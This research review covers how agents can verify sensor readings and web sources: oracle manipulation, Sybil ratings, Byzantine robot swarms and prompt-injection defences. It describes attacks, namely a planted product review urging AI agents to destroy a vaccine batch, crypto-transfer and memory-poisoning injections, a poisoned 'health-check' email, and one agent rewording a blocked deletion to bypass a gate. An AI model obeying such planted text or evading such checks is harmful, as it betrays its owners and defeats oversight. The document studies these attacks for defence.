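The reliability figures are harder to justify when someone may be attacking the sensors. A thermometer may have been right 90% of the time over several years, but that record reflects only ordinary faults. An attacker can leave the thermometer alone until a false reading would be useful to them.

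The same idea can work when the witnesses are language models. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a blockchain on which several models answer a question and vote on one another's answers. Each model's voting weight depends on the quality of its responses and on how far the others trust it. In simulations, this produced better answers than a single model did. But if the models all read the supplier's page, that page is the only witness, and their agreement is little evidence that it is right.

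### Three copies of one report

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the witnesses make their errors independently. If three websites copy their recall notices from one feed that is right 90% of the time, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the odds that the notice is right stay at 9 to 1 (90%).

Often the agent won't know whether the sources are connected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the three reports come from one feed and a 90% chance that they are independent. If the statement is true, the probability of three confirmations is

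$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9^3 = 0.746$

and if it is false, the probability is

$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0109$

The ratio is about 68 to 1, so a small suspicion of copying cuts the apparent odds by more than 90%. Adding more witnesses under the same suspicion would help little.

Physical sensors can share a cause of error without exchanging any data. One hair dryer can heat three thermometers on the same shelf, and three thermometers of the same model may have the same software fault. A better second witness measures a different quantity, such as the cooling unit's power use. If the room were really at 12 °C, the unit would normally be drawing more power, so an attacker faking that temperature would also have to falsify the electricity meter.

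Signatures can help detect copies. If each report carries its original source's signature, the agent's software can detect that three websites passed on the same signed notice and count it once. Copying is harder to detect when the copier signs the data as its own. Pacheco and colleagues describe this risk in systems that pay for accurate reports, where a participant can wait for the others to report and then submit an average of the most trusted reports. They suggest having everyone submit an encrypted report first and reveal it only after the deadline.

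### Ratings and false identities

All these methods also assume that each report comes from a different participant. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities to outvote the honest participants. An attacker who adds three invented thermometers to two real ones controls the median. A permissioned blockchain limits these attacks by admitting only approved organisations, but an open network of agents needs another way to decide whose reports count.

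One candidate is a public record of how each agent has behaved, such as the reputation register of the proposed Ethereum standard ERC-8004. After dealing with an agent, a client can score it and attach labels to show what the score measures.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating recorded under the standard on three blockchains, from its launch on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 until 13 May. They found more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 ratings. The standard's register for checks on agents' work was not yet in use on any of the three blockchains.

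| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
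| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers by tracing who first funded their accounts. A new account needs some currency to pay its first fees, so they grouped accounts whose first funds could be traced to the same source. A shared funder is evidence of common control but not proof. The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion, since the largest groups moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels.

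The standard forbids an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can do so from a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had no record of sending the kind of payment that agents there normally accept.

The arithmetic makes matters worse. The register's built-in summary is a mean, and the contract accepts scores up to $10^{38}$ in either direction. To move an agent with $n$ ratings from a mean of $m$ to a target of $\tau$, an attacker needs a single rating of

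$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would stop this, but on each of the three blockchains the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach a mean of 90.

Taking the median would limit the effect of single extreme ratings, as it does with thermometer readings, but it fails once an attacker supplies more than half of the ratings. To outnumber 100 honest ratings on Base, an attacker would need 101 false ones, which would cost about 27 cents at the median fee.

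The standard's designers did not intend the raw mean to measure trust. They expect users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to build better scores from the ratings. Xiong and colleagues reply that these services would use the same ungrounded ratings, and that the expected system for judging reviewers doesn't exist yet. For now, a cold-store agent that looked up an unknown carrier in the register would learn almost nothing about it.

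Proposed improvements try to make it harder to gain influence by creating false identities. *AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorising payments between agents, uses a network in which participants extend a limited amount of trust to others. However much false identities vouch for one another, honest agents do not extend more trust to the group, so its total influence stays limited.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes weighting each piece of past work by how rigorously verifiers checked it, and keeping separate records for different kinds of task. A carrier's punctual deliveries would then not count as evidence that its thermometers are accurate. The design is still a concept. Its open problems include collusion between agents and verifiers, and how to treat honest newcomers, who have no record.

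### Experiments with robot swarms

The closest tests of using a blockchain to verify what agents perceive come from robotics. In these experiments, small robots measure a feature of a test arena, exchange reports over short distances and maintain a shared blockchain. Some of the robots are Byzantine, meaning they may fail in any way, including by lying. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how far false reports shift the result.

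In an early example, which Strobel and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2023, a robot swarm with a fixed membership had to agree on what share of the floor tiles was white. To submit an estimate, a robot had to deposit tokens, which it received from an initial allowance or earned by reporting well. A smart contract rewarded the robot if its estimate was within ten percentage points of the swarm's current mean. Otherwise the robot got nothing, so robots that kept reporting outliers eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

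Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, reran this method in simulation with a swarm of eight robots that others could join. The true share of white tiles was 25%. When the swarm started out healthy and a robot that always reported 0% joined every two minutes, the estimate converged on the right value. When half of the original robots always reported 0%, the method failed even though every newcomer was honest. The false reports had pulled the mean towards zero, so an honest report of 25% was more than ten percentage points away and the contract rejected it as an outlier.

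"Smart" liars did damage without ever being rejected. The contract's rule was public, so they reported values 0.09 below the current mean, just inside the limit, and added a little random noise to hide their coordination. In the rerun, they pulled the estimate towards zero.

A simple calculation shows when this works. If a share $p$ of the accepted reports comes from smart liars and the honest reports average $h$, the mean settles at

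$m = h - 0.09 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$

If one third of the witnesses lie, the mean falls from an honest average of 25% to 20.5%. If about 53% lie, the mean falls more than ten points below the honest average. The contract then rejects typical honest reports, and nothing stops the mean from falling to zero. If honest reports were noisy, the contract would start rejecting some of them at a lower share of liars.

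### Swarm Oracle

Pacheco and colleagues used 12 real robots with cheap cameras. The arena had a red, a green and a blue landmark, and the robots had to agree on the colour of the one marked as valuable, which was the red one. Their method has four steps:

1. A robot drives up to a landmark, reads its colour and label, and submits a report with a vote and a deposit of reputation tokens.
2. A smart contract groups reports of similar colours. Each group becomes a proposal.
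3. Once the deposits on a proposal exceed two thirds of the amount that all the robots together could deposit on it, the contract accepts or rejects it by majority, weighted by deposit.
4. Robots on the losing side forfeit their deposits to the winners, who also receive newly issued tokens. Robots that did not vote keep their tokens but own a smaller share of the total.

If the threshold were higher than two-thirds, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent. If it were lower, they could supply more than half of the deposits on a proposal and decide it themselves.

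The team ran 200 trials with real robots and up to four attackers, a third of the swarm. Some attackers voted for the wrong landmarks, some refused to vote and some did both. With up to three attackers, the error stayed below 20 units of colour distance, on a scale where black and white are about 442 apart. The results were as accurate as in the trials without attackers, whereas a plain average of all reports was often far off. With four attackers, the real robots still never agreed on a wrong answer, but they took much longer to decide.

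In a fourth kind of attack, robots formed a wall in front of the red landmark and shone blue lights to confuse the other robots' cameras. These attackers delayed agreement as much as those that combined false votes with silence, and lost their reputation more slowly. The contract could penalise a bad report but could not identify the robots that caused it.

In 400 longer simulated trials, all with four attackers, the swarm usually recovered. After about five agreements, the average time to reach the next one had fallen from 6 to 3.7 minutes because the attackers had lost most of their tokens. In five trials, however, the attackers won early decisions, probably with the help of honest robots' mistakes. They ended up with more than 60% of the tokens, because a system that takes reputation from the losing side strengthens liars whenever they win.

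### A swarm that votes out its members

Zakir and colleagues next tested a method in which robots vote on which members to remove. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the others' recent estimates and lists the robots it suspects. The smart contract removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. Each robot may keep its method of identifying suspects private, so lying robots can't escape suspicion by staying just within a published limit.

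One experiment started with 12 simulated robots, four of them Byzantine. For each robot removed, three new ones joined, each with a 50% chance of being Byzantine. When the Byzantine robots were smart liars, the swarm's estimate stayed within five percentage points of the true 25%. Liars remained around one third of the swarm, and the formula above gives an error of 4.5 points for that share. Much of the success therefore came from keeping the liars in the minority, even though many stayed in the swarm.

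Another experiment began with 12 honest robots and added only Byzantine ones. The outcome depended on how many valid estimates newcomers needed before they could vote on removals. When they needed only one, the Byzantine robots gained votes quickly and removed honest robots, and in some periods the whole swarm was Byzantine. When they needed ten, the Byzantine share still rose as high as 80%, but the honest robots kept control of the votes. That share fell below a third during the last 15 minutes, when no more Byzantine robots joined.

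The team repeated this experiment once for each of four settings, starting with eight real robots. The number of robots changed much as it had in the simulations.

The voting also removed honest robots. The detection rule treats near-identical estimates from three or more robots as a sign of collusion, but honest robots also give similar estimates when they measure the same floor well. The reports alone may not show whether witnesses agree because they are right or because they are copying one another.

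The experiments prevented Sybil attacks mainly by limiting entry. The 2023 study and *Swarm Oracle* used a fixed group of robots. In the self-governing swarm, newcomers arrived in limited numbers, mostly to replace robots that had been voted out, and had to complete the waiting period before voting. The researchers set the rate of entry themselves and did not test how an open swarm would enforce it against someone who registers a thousand nonexistent robots. The ratings under ERC-8004 show what can happen when new identities cost almost nothing and can vote immediately.

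For the cold store, these results support using a small group of known witnesses with certificates from a trusted authority. But the robots had simple sensors and followed fixed programs, unlike a language model reading web pages. Their task also had a numerical answer that every honest robot could measure for itself, which isn't true of checking a recall notice behind a login.

### The Paris weather sensor

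Outside the laboratory, a lot of money can depend on what an oracle reports. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people bet on future events, and the bets pay out according to whatever outcome the market's oracle reports.

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Paris's Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden rise in temperature and then a quick fall. DL News reported that several new Polymarket accounts had won large bets on the weather in Paris on those days. France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint for tampering, citing physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data.

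French authorities were investigating suspected tampering with the sensor used to measure daily temperatures for Paris, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that one trader won thousands of dollars, and it raised a hair dryer, a lighter or a lucky coincidence as possible explanations. Coincidence looks unlikely because meteorologists concluded that the temperature rise could not have been natural, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May, but the tampering was still under investigation and had not been confirmed.

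If someone did heat the sensor, the case is much like the warmed probe in the cold store. A signature on the reading would have been valid, and a hundred oracles copying the airport's figure would have agreed. Comparison did expose the anomaly, because meteorologists know how fast air can warm in the evening, but only after the bets had been won. An automatic check against nearby weather stations could have delayed the payout while someone investigated the difference.

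### A settlement decided by token holders

Most questions on Polymarket can't be settled by a sensor, so the platform uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, typically $750. If nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days, the outcome stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. A challenger has to match the deposit. Holders of UMA's token then vote on the dispute, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens the voter has committed. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their committed tokens.

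In March 2025, a prediction market with about $7 million in trading covered whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No agreement existed when someone proposed "yes" as the outcome. Another participant challenged the proposal, but the token holders confirmed it, and the market paid out as if the deal had been agreed.

Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* attributes the result to one large token holder. ForkLog, citing a journalist, reported that this holder voted with 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the total vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds.

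A quarter of the votes is well short of the 65% that UMA requires, so others must have voted the same way. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) offers an explanation. Voters gain by siding with the majority, whatever the facts are. The truth is usually the obvious answer to settle on. But if a large token holder visibly backs a false answer early, others may fear losing tokens by voting against it.

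The same review found in 2025 that the five largest UMA accounts held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held more than 65%, enough to decide any dispute. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) also warns that a small group can determine outcomes when voting power is concentrated or few people take part.

UMA's defence is supposed to be economic, in that gaining control of the vote should cost more than anyone could win by it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, tested this on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In simplified form, the condition is

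$\alpha B \ge G$

where $B$ is the value of the tokens committed to voting, $\alpha$ the share needed to win (0.65) and $G$ the most that someone could gain from a false outcome. They estimated $G$ from the money at stake in each market when the challenge came. In 24 markets the condition failed, so a false result could have been worth more than all the tokens needed to produce it.

Even where the condition holds, it protects less than it seems to, because attackers who win the vote keep their tokens. They lose money only if the attack lowers the token's price, and this loss has no fixed relation to what they gained in a particular market. A lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

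### Why a penalty needs a fact to check against

Deposits are meant to make lying expensive. Suppose a witness receives a reward $w$ for reporting the same answer as the majority and forfeits a deposit $d$ otherwise. If $q$ is the probability that the majority will report a certain answer, the witness can expect to earn

$q w - (1-q) d$

by reporting that answer too. Whether the answer is true does not appear in the formula. A larger deposit gives the witness a stronger reason to predict the others correctly, which leads to honest reports only as long as the witness expects the others to be honest.

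In the Ukraine market, the voters who correctly said that no agreement existed were the ones who stood to lose tokens, because UMA's design treats the winning vote as the correct outcome. The contract had nothing else to check the votes against. Suzuki concedes that there is also nothing to check oracles against when they all sign the same falsehood.

To add the missing check, Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who believes a vote was wrong put down a deposit and appeal to a second, more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer found the vote incorrect, the voters behind it would lose their stake, and part of the money would compensate the people cheated. The stake would stay locked for a time after each vote so that it could still be taken if an appeal succeeded.

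Their design also pays voters to check the evidence. In a simulation based on past disputes, rewards of about $120 were enough for 99% of the markets it could cover, assuming that checking costs a voter $1 on average. The researchers have not tried the system with real voters. The design also brings back the trusted party that a token vote was supposed to replace, although that party would act only on appeals. This seems a reasonable exchange, since more than half of the disputes in their data arose because someone had proposed an outcome too early, a mistake that a vote can correct.

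Some disputes have no underlying fact to check. One Polymarket controversy was over whether clothes worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, counted as a suit. Liu and colleagues accept that penalties make no sense in such a case, because no evidence would settle it. The remedy is to define the terms beforehand. The warehouse and the supplier, for example, would have to agree whether "the room is above 8 °C" refers to the average temperature or that of the warmest shelf.

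The cold store has an advantage over a prediction market because reports can often be checked later against physical evidence. Many vaccine vials carry a label that permanently changes colour with exposure to heat. If the carrier's sensors reported 5 °C for the whole journey but the labels show heat damage on arrival, taking the carrier's deposit through the contract would be justified, provided that someone other than the carrier reads the labels. The deposit would have to stay locked until that inspection and exceed what the carrier could gain by lying. If a false report of 12 °C leads the agent to destroy the batch before the inspection, the labels are destroyed too.

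## What the agent does with a verified source

The vaccine supplier's product page lists storage ranges and recalled batches, with customer reviews below. One reviewer writes a few lines of ordinary praise, then adds that AI agents should treat batch 4471 as recalled, have it destroyed and order a replacement from a particular shop. The supplier's server signs the whole page, as it does every day, and the cold-store agent downloads it.

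All the checks described so far succeed. The signature matches the supplier's key, the certificate is valid and the page is new. A web proof would confirm that the supplier's site sent it, the hash on the ledger would match, and a second witness opening the page would find the same review. These results are all correct, because the supplier did publish the page and nobody altered it, but whether the batch survives depends on what the agent does next.

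### Why signing whole pages is too coarse

A signed page can contain text by many authors, and the supplier can vouch for only some of it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) treats content as untrusted whenever the page's owner cannot vouch for it, including listings copied from other companies. Owners know which parts of their pages show such content. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and found that 15 to 30 selectors, short rules that pick out parts of a page, covered all the untrusted regions of each site. Signed fragments would separate trusted from untrusted text in the same way, and would still work after another agent passed the text on.

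Some tasks require untrusted content. A shopping agent, for example, cannot judge a product's quality without its reviews. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), a second, quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers. The agent that makes the purchase sees only these integers, so a review cannot pass it written instructions. A hostile review might still cause the second model to return a false score.

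Finer labels don't help if the publisher is the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) discusses providers that legitimately control the text about their own products and use it to manipulate agents. For example, a dishonest supplier could put "reorder every week" in its signed storage instructions.

### Telling the model where text came from

The simplest way to use provenance is to write it into the model's context, the text the model reads before it responds. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that puts each input between tags marking it as the user's or a tool's. The tags can carry a hash so that ordinary software can reject an altered input. Further instructions tell the model to treat tagged content as untrusted and not to follow orders in it.

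The 18 authors, most of whom work in industry, present a specification but report no measurements. The software enforces the hash, but the warning works only if the model follows it. The authors acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested such tags on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency. The team, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, first posted a reply on X asking an ElizaOS agent to send 0.001 ether to "my other account", and the agent sent real money. This attack failed once the team tagged replies as untrusted data.

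The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. An attacker sends the agent a Discord message that contains malicious instructions but ends with a harmless question. The agent answers the question and stores the whole message. When another user later asks for a transfer on X, the agent retrieves the stored instructions and sends the money to the attacker. The tags did not prevent this, because the hostile text reached the model as part of the agent's own history. Training the model to resist such attacks worked better than instructing it to do so in the prompt.

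In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried a similar attack on the security warning in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address, and the agent saves a summary. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email. The researchers gave a leading model this request, the saved summary and OpenClaw's warning. In 19 of 20 trials, the model scheduled a task that would report to the attacker's address. A two-stage version succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. These are small samples from one unnamed model, but they show that a warning can fail when the owner's request points to the attacker's text.

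Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, examined how models respond to cryptographic evidence about the security of the computer on which the agent runs. Verifying a page the agent reads is a different check, but in both cases the model receives the result as text and has to decide how much to rely on it.

The study uses a proposed arrangement called an NDAI zone, in which two agents negotiate the sale of an invention inside a trusted execution environment. If they reach no deal, the program deletes everything they disclosed, so the seller's agent can describe the invention freely if it really is in such an environment. The researchers gave ten models ten inventions to sell under four conditions and ran each combination five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each seller disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

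| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a protected environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

The unsupported claim raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 on average, though its effect varied widely between models. The attestation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.237 to 0.640 and hardly affected GPT-5.2's. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.531, although the evidence was favourable. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40% to 99%.

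The attestation was simulated by a tool that returned only "true" or "false". A model that distrusted "true" was not necessarily wrong, because it could not check the result. The study also assumes that more disclosure means more confidence in the environment. All ten models are now at least eight months old, and newer ones may weigh the evidence better. Still, the results are a reason not to leave the decision to the model. If the cold-store software reported that the supplier's signature was valid, one model might trust the page more and another less.

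### Building provenance into the model's processing

A designer can change how the model processes text from a source instead of describing the source to it in words. In each layer of a language model, a calculation called attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In an ordinary model, this calculation includes no separate signal for who wrote a token.

Contextual Integrity Verification, which Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, presents, gives every token a trust level. The levels run from the system's instructions at the top through the user, tools and documents to the web at the bottom. The software seals token $x_i$, its trust level $T_i$ and its position $i$ with a secret key $K$:

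$tag_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(x_i|T_i|i)$

An HMAC tag is a keyed hash. Changing a token or raising its trust level invalidates the tag, and the software then stops the request. The operator's server creates these tags after the text arrives, so they protect the trust label inside the system but do not prove who wrote the text.

Attention then follows the labels. Gupta's formula for how strongly token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

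$s_{ij} = -\infty \text{ if } T_i < T_j, \text{ otherwise } q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the model computes from the two tokens and $d$ is their length. A score of $-\infty$ gives token $j$ no weight at all.

Gupta offers a proof that lower-trust tokens cannot influence higher-trust ones, but the printed formula blocks influence in the opposite direction. It stops web text from drawing on the user's request and lets more trusted text draw on web text. For the proof to work, the formula would need to apply when $T_i > T_j$. Even the corrected formula would not protect the agent's answer from a web page the agent has read. Generated tokens take the lowest trust level of the text before them, so the answer would count as web-level text, which the page is allowed to influence.

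The reported measurements are much better than this analysis would suggest. Gupta, the sole author, tested the method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 346 attack prompts in two collections. The undefended model failed on 54% of one collection and 48% of the other, and the protected model failed on none. On ten kinds of ordinary task, 93.1% of the protected model's output tokens matched those of the undefended model, and the method blocked no legitimate request. Response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The published description does not explain these results because its formula and proof contradict each other, so the results need independent replication.

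Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, retrain the model to use labels. The Texas A&M researchers call their design a provenance-aware transformer, after the type of neural network behind current language models. The application assigns every token to a numbered ring:

- Ring 0: the operator's instructions
- Ring 1: the model's own output
- Ring 2: the user's input and other permitted content
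- Ring 3: untrusted outside content

The model adds a learned signal for the ring to each token, and the attention score gains a term that depends on the two rings:

$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + B_{r_i,r_j}$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rings of the two tokens. The term $B$ starts out strongly negative when the model's output or the user's text draws on Ring 3, and near zero otherwise. In training, the model first learns to handle ordinary tasks with the new labels, then learns to ignore instructions in Ring 3.

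The team tested four openly available models. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Only the SEP attacks resemble the training data.

| Attack set | Examples | Undefended | Similar training without rings | With rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 4,375 | 32.50% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack | 8,256 | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 178 | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
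| Math-Tutor | 3,800 | 17.22% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

Training alone removed most of the risk, and the rings helped mainly against unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers switched off the attention term in the finished model, attacks succeeded in 68% to 90% of cases. Two attack programs that optimised hostile text with full access to the model's internals succeeded about half the time against the undefended model and less than 2% of the time against the protected one.

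In a comparison of general answers, a judging model preferred the protected Llama to the original 48.8% of the time after correcting for length. It preferred the protected version of Mistral, another of the four models, 42.7% of the time. But the comparison used open-ended instructions, so it hardly tested the main drawback, which is losing useful information from outside documents. The researchers acknowledge that the model suppresses legitimate Ring 3 content along with attacks.

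The labelling in part of the experiment also favoured the defence. In the training examples based on SEP, the researchers put only the injected instruction in Ring 3 and left the surrounding document in Ring 2. An application that downloads the supplier's page has no label marking the hostile sentence. If it puts the whole page in Ring 3, the agent may lose the storage range along with the review. If it puts the page in Ring 2, the defence does not block the review. Signed fragments could solve this by showing the application which statements are the supplier's own.

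### Enforcing rules outside the model

A rule outside the model can block an action even after hostile text has manipulated the model. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines such rules with cryptographic records of the agent's instructions and memory. The paper comes from MACAW Security, whose platform it builds on, and ROOST.tools.

Their "authenticated context" is the agent's stored history, linked by a chain of hashes. Each time the agent uses a tool, the software calculates

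$H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_n|\sigma_n|r_n)$

where $H_n$ is the previous hash, $\sigma_n$ the signature on the request to the tool, and $r_n$ the result. Suppose the agent downloads an honest version of the supplier's page, $r_0$, and the software calculates $H_1$. That night an intruder adds a false recall to the stored copy, making it $r_0'$. The next check calculates

$H_1' = \mathrm{SHA256}(H_0|\sigma_0|r_0')$

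which does not match $H_1$, so the software detects the change.

If the hostile review was already on the page when the agent downloaded the page, $r_0$ contains the review and $H_1$ is the correct hash of $r_0$. Every later check therefore succeeds, as it would with BlockA2A's hashes.

The design's other part, "authenticated prompts", can stop some of these attacks. Each instruction carries a signed policy listing allowed and forbidden resources. When the agent derives a new instruction from an old one, the new policy allows only what the old policy, the tool's policy and the organisation's policy all allow:

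$A_{new} = A_{old} \cap A_{tool} \cap A_{org}$

It also forbids anything that any of the three forbids. Rajagopalan and Rao sketch proofs that derived instructions can never gain permissions. If the warehouse gave the daily page check a read-only policy, the review could not use that task to have a batch destroyed. A policy would help less if the task were to read recalls and act on them, because it would then have to allow destroying a batch.

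Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection, no false alarms and 1.8% overhead across six categories of attack. They describe one example per category but do not state how many cases they ran, and they left the full evaluation for a later version. In their injection example, a document contains an instruction to search for a file called "credentials.txt", and the system blocks the search because the policy forbids names containing "credential". That rule would work without a hash, as would the limits in Jan and colleagues' smart contract. Rajagopalan and Rao concede that their system enforces policies without establishing whether those policies are complete or correct, and that it cannot prevent misuse of legitimate permissions.

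In simplified form, the rule of Maloyan and Namiot's provenance gate is

$\mathrm{Allow}(a) \iff \Pi_a \subseteq T \text{ or } \mathrm{Approved}(a)$

where $\Pi_a$ is the set of sources that contributed to action $a$ and $T$ is the set of sources the owner trusts. The gate also refuses unknown kinds of action and any action with an input of unrecorded origin.

Text that the model writes inherits the sources of everything in its context, so an attacker's words keep their source label when the model paraphrases them. In the health-check attack, $\Pi_a$ contains both the owner and the unknown sender of the email. The sender is not in $T$, so the gate blocks the scheduled task unless the owner approves it on a separate device that the model cannot control. Each approval expires, works once and covers a hash of the exact action, so the agent cannot reuse it with a different web address.

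Maloyan and Namiot sketch a proof that every action the gate allows either rests only on trusted sources or has a valid approval. The proof depends on seven assumptions, including that every relevant read and write passes through a monitored point. Their software covers five of the ten points they define. It passes 42 tests, but 13 of these only check that OpenClaw's source code contains the lines the paper cites. They have specified a larger study, with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 harmless tasks, but have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops or how much useful work it blocks.

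*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of the same name, built at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, that separates permission to act from permission to move data. The gate first checks whether the operator or a genuine approval authorises the action. A sentence in a file saying that the user approved all refunds does not count as approval. The gate then compares the data in the action with material the agent has read, using overlapping 12-character fragments, and applies rules about where material from each source may go.

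Many of the paper's 153 recorded attack sequences were run without AGATE, so they don't measure its detection rate. The closest test involved 12 business tasks, such as refunds and deleting mail. The agent made the targeted call in all 12 tasks on a platform where AGATE could only observe, and in two on a platform where AGATE could block, though one of those two calls was a legitimate message. The platforms differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate AGATE's effect.

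The other call was a real bypass. After AGATE blocked an attempt to delete mail permanently, the agent rewrote the details of the request, and the new wording no longer matched the recorded text. Maloyan and Namiot's rule would still label the rewritten request as coming from an untrusted source, because the rule tracks everything in the model's context instead of looking for copied text.

AGATE also blocked steps in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse of text, two came from mistaken matches on file names, and one correctly followed the configured rule. The team did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, and the paper does not prove that the gate stops every attack of a given kind.

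### What untrusted data may authorise

Some defences try to recognise hostile text. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) reports 94% detection with a system that keeps a "provenance ledger". The ledger's trust scores come from a classifier that looks for signs of an attack, so a well-disguised instruction can still get a good score. An attacker can also keep rewording an instruction until it passes.

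Supporters of gates reply that the agent doesn't need to recognise hostile text if untrusted data can never authorise an action. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) states that when a model reads untrusted data, its privileges must drop to those of the data's source. A customer reviewer has no right to destroy the warehouse's stock, so an agent that has just read the review loses that right. The argument is strong in the case of the hostile review because the protection doesn't depend on whether the review persuades the agent.

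The rule is harder to apply to perception, because an agent must act on outside information. The cold-store agent cannot turn up the cooling unless a sensor reading is allowed to justify it. The warehouse's operator must decide which sources may authorise which actions, and the gate will then accept whatever those sources report, including a reading from a heated sensor.

The rule can also block a lot of useful work. *SPA* (2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel, with planted attacks. SPA's agent makes a plan first, and a strict rule then checks how data flows through the plan. With the rule, none of 949 attacks succeeded, compared with four without it, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%. Most failures occurred because plans passed untrusted tool output to a tool that accepts only trusted data. For example,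 to pay a bill, the agent has to use the amount on the bill, which is untrusted.

Other designs had smaller reported losses. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which limits the types of action available for a task, lost 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo. A strict rule can block an agent for the rest of a task once it has read anything untrusted. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by letting the agent examine such data in a separate context, so the main one stays clean. In tests on simulated office work and a security benchmark, its agents achieved 64.2% to 91% of the possible utility, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These figures come from different tasks, models and policies, so they don't establish which design is better.

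Asking the user for confirmation can preserve legitimate work that would be lost by filtering on source alone. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering an agent's memories by source cut the share of legitimate actions it carried out from 93% to 53%. The paper's system instead asks the user for a one-time confirmation when an action relies on outside content that nothing else supports. The paper reports that this system completes as much legitimate work as an undefended agent.

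Confirmation, however, leaves part of the checking to the user. People pay less attention when requests are frequent, and the owner in the health-check example might approve the attacker's address without recognising it. Attackers can also plant false warnings that make an agent withhold legitimate actions. In the cold store, refusing can do as much harm as acting wrongly, because the vaccines could spoil if a gate rejects every reading during a dispute over a certificate. *PROVISO* (2026) therefore has the agent compare a proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal, and choose the one that better serves the user's task.

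Even when the gate works perfectly, untrusted text can influence which permitted action the agent chooses. *Bounded Agents* found 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so a limit on action types could not separate them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a program that only summarises reviews and has no tools to misuse, yet a hostile review can still make its summary promote one product or discredit another. The text does not need to contain a command. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single polluted page shifted up to 27% of consumer recommendations to a product that did not exist. If a person then approved the purchase, the gate would allow it.

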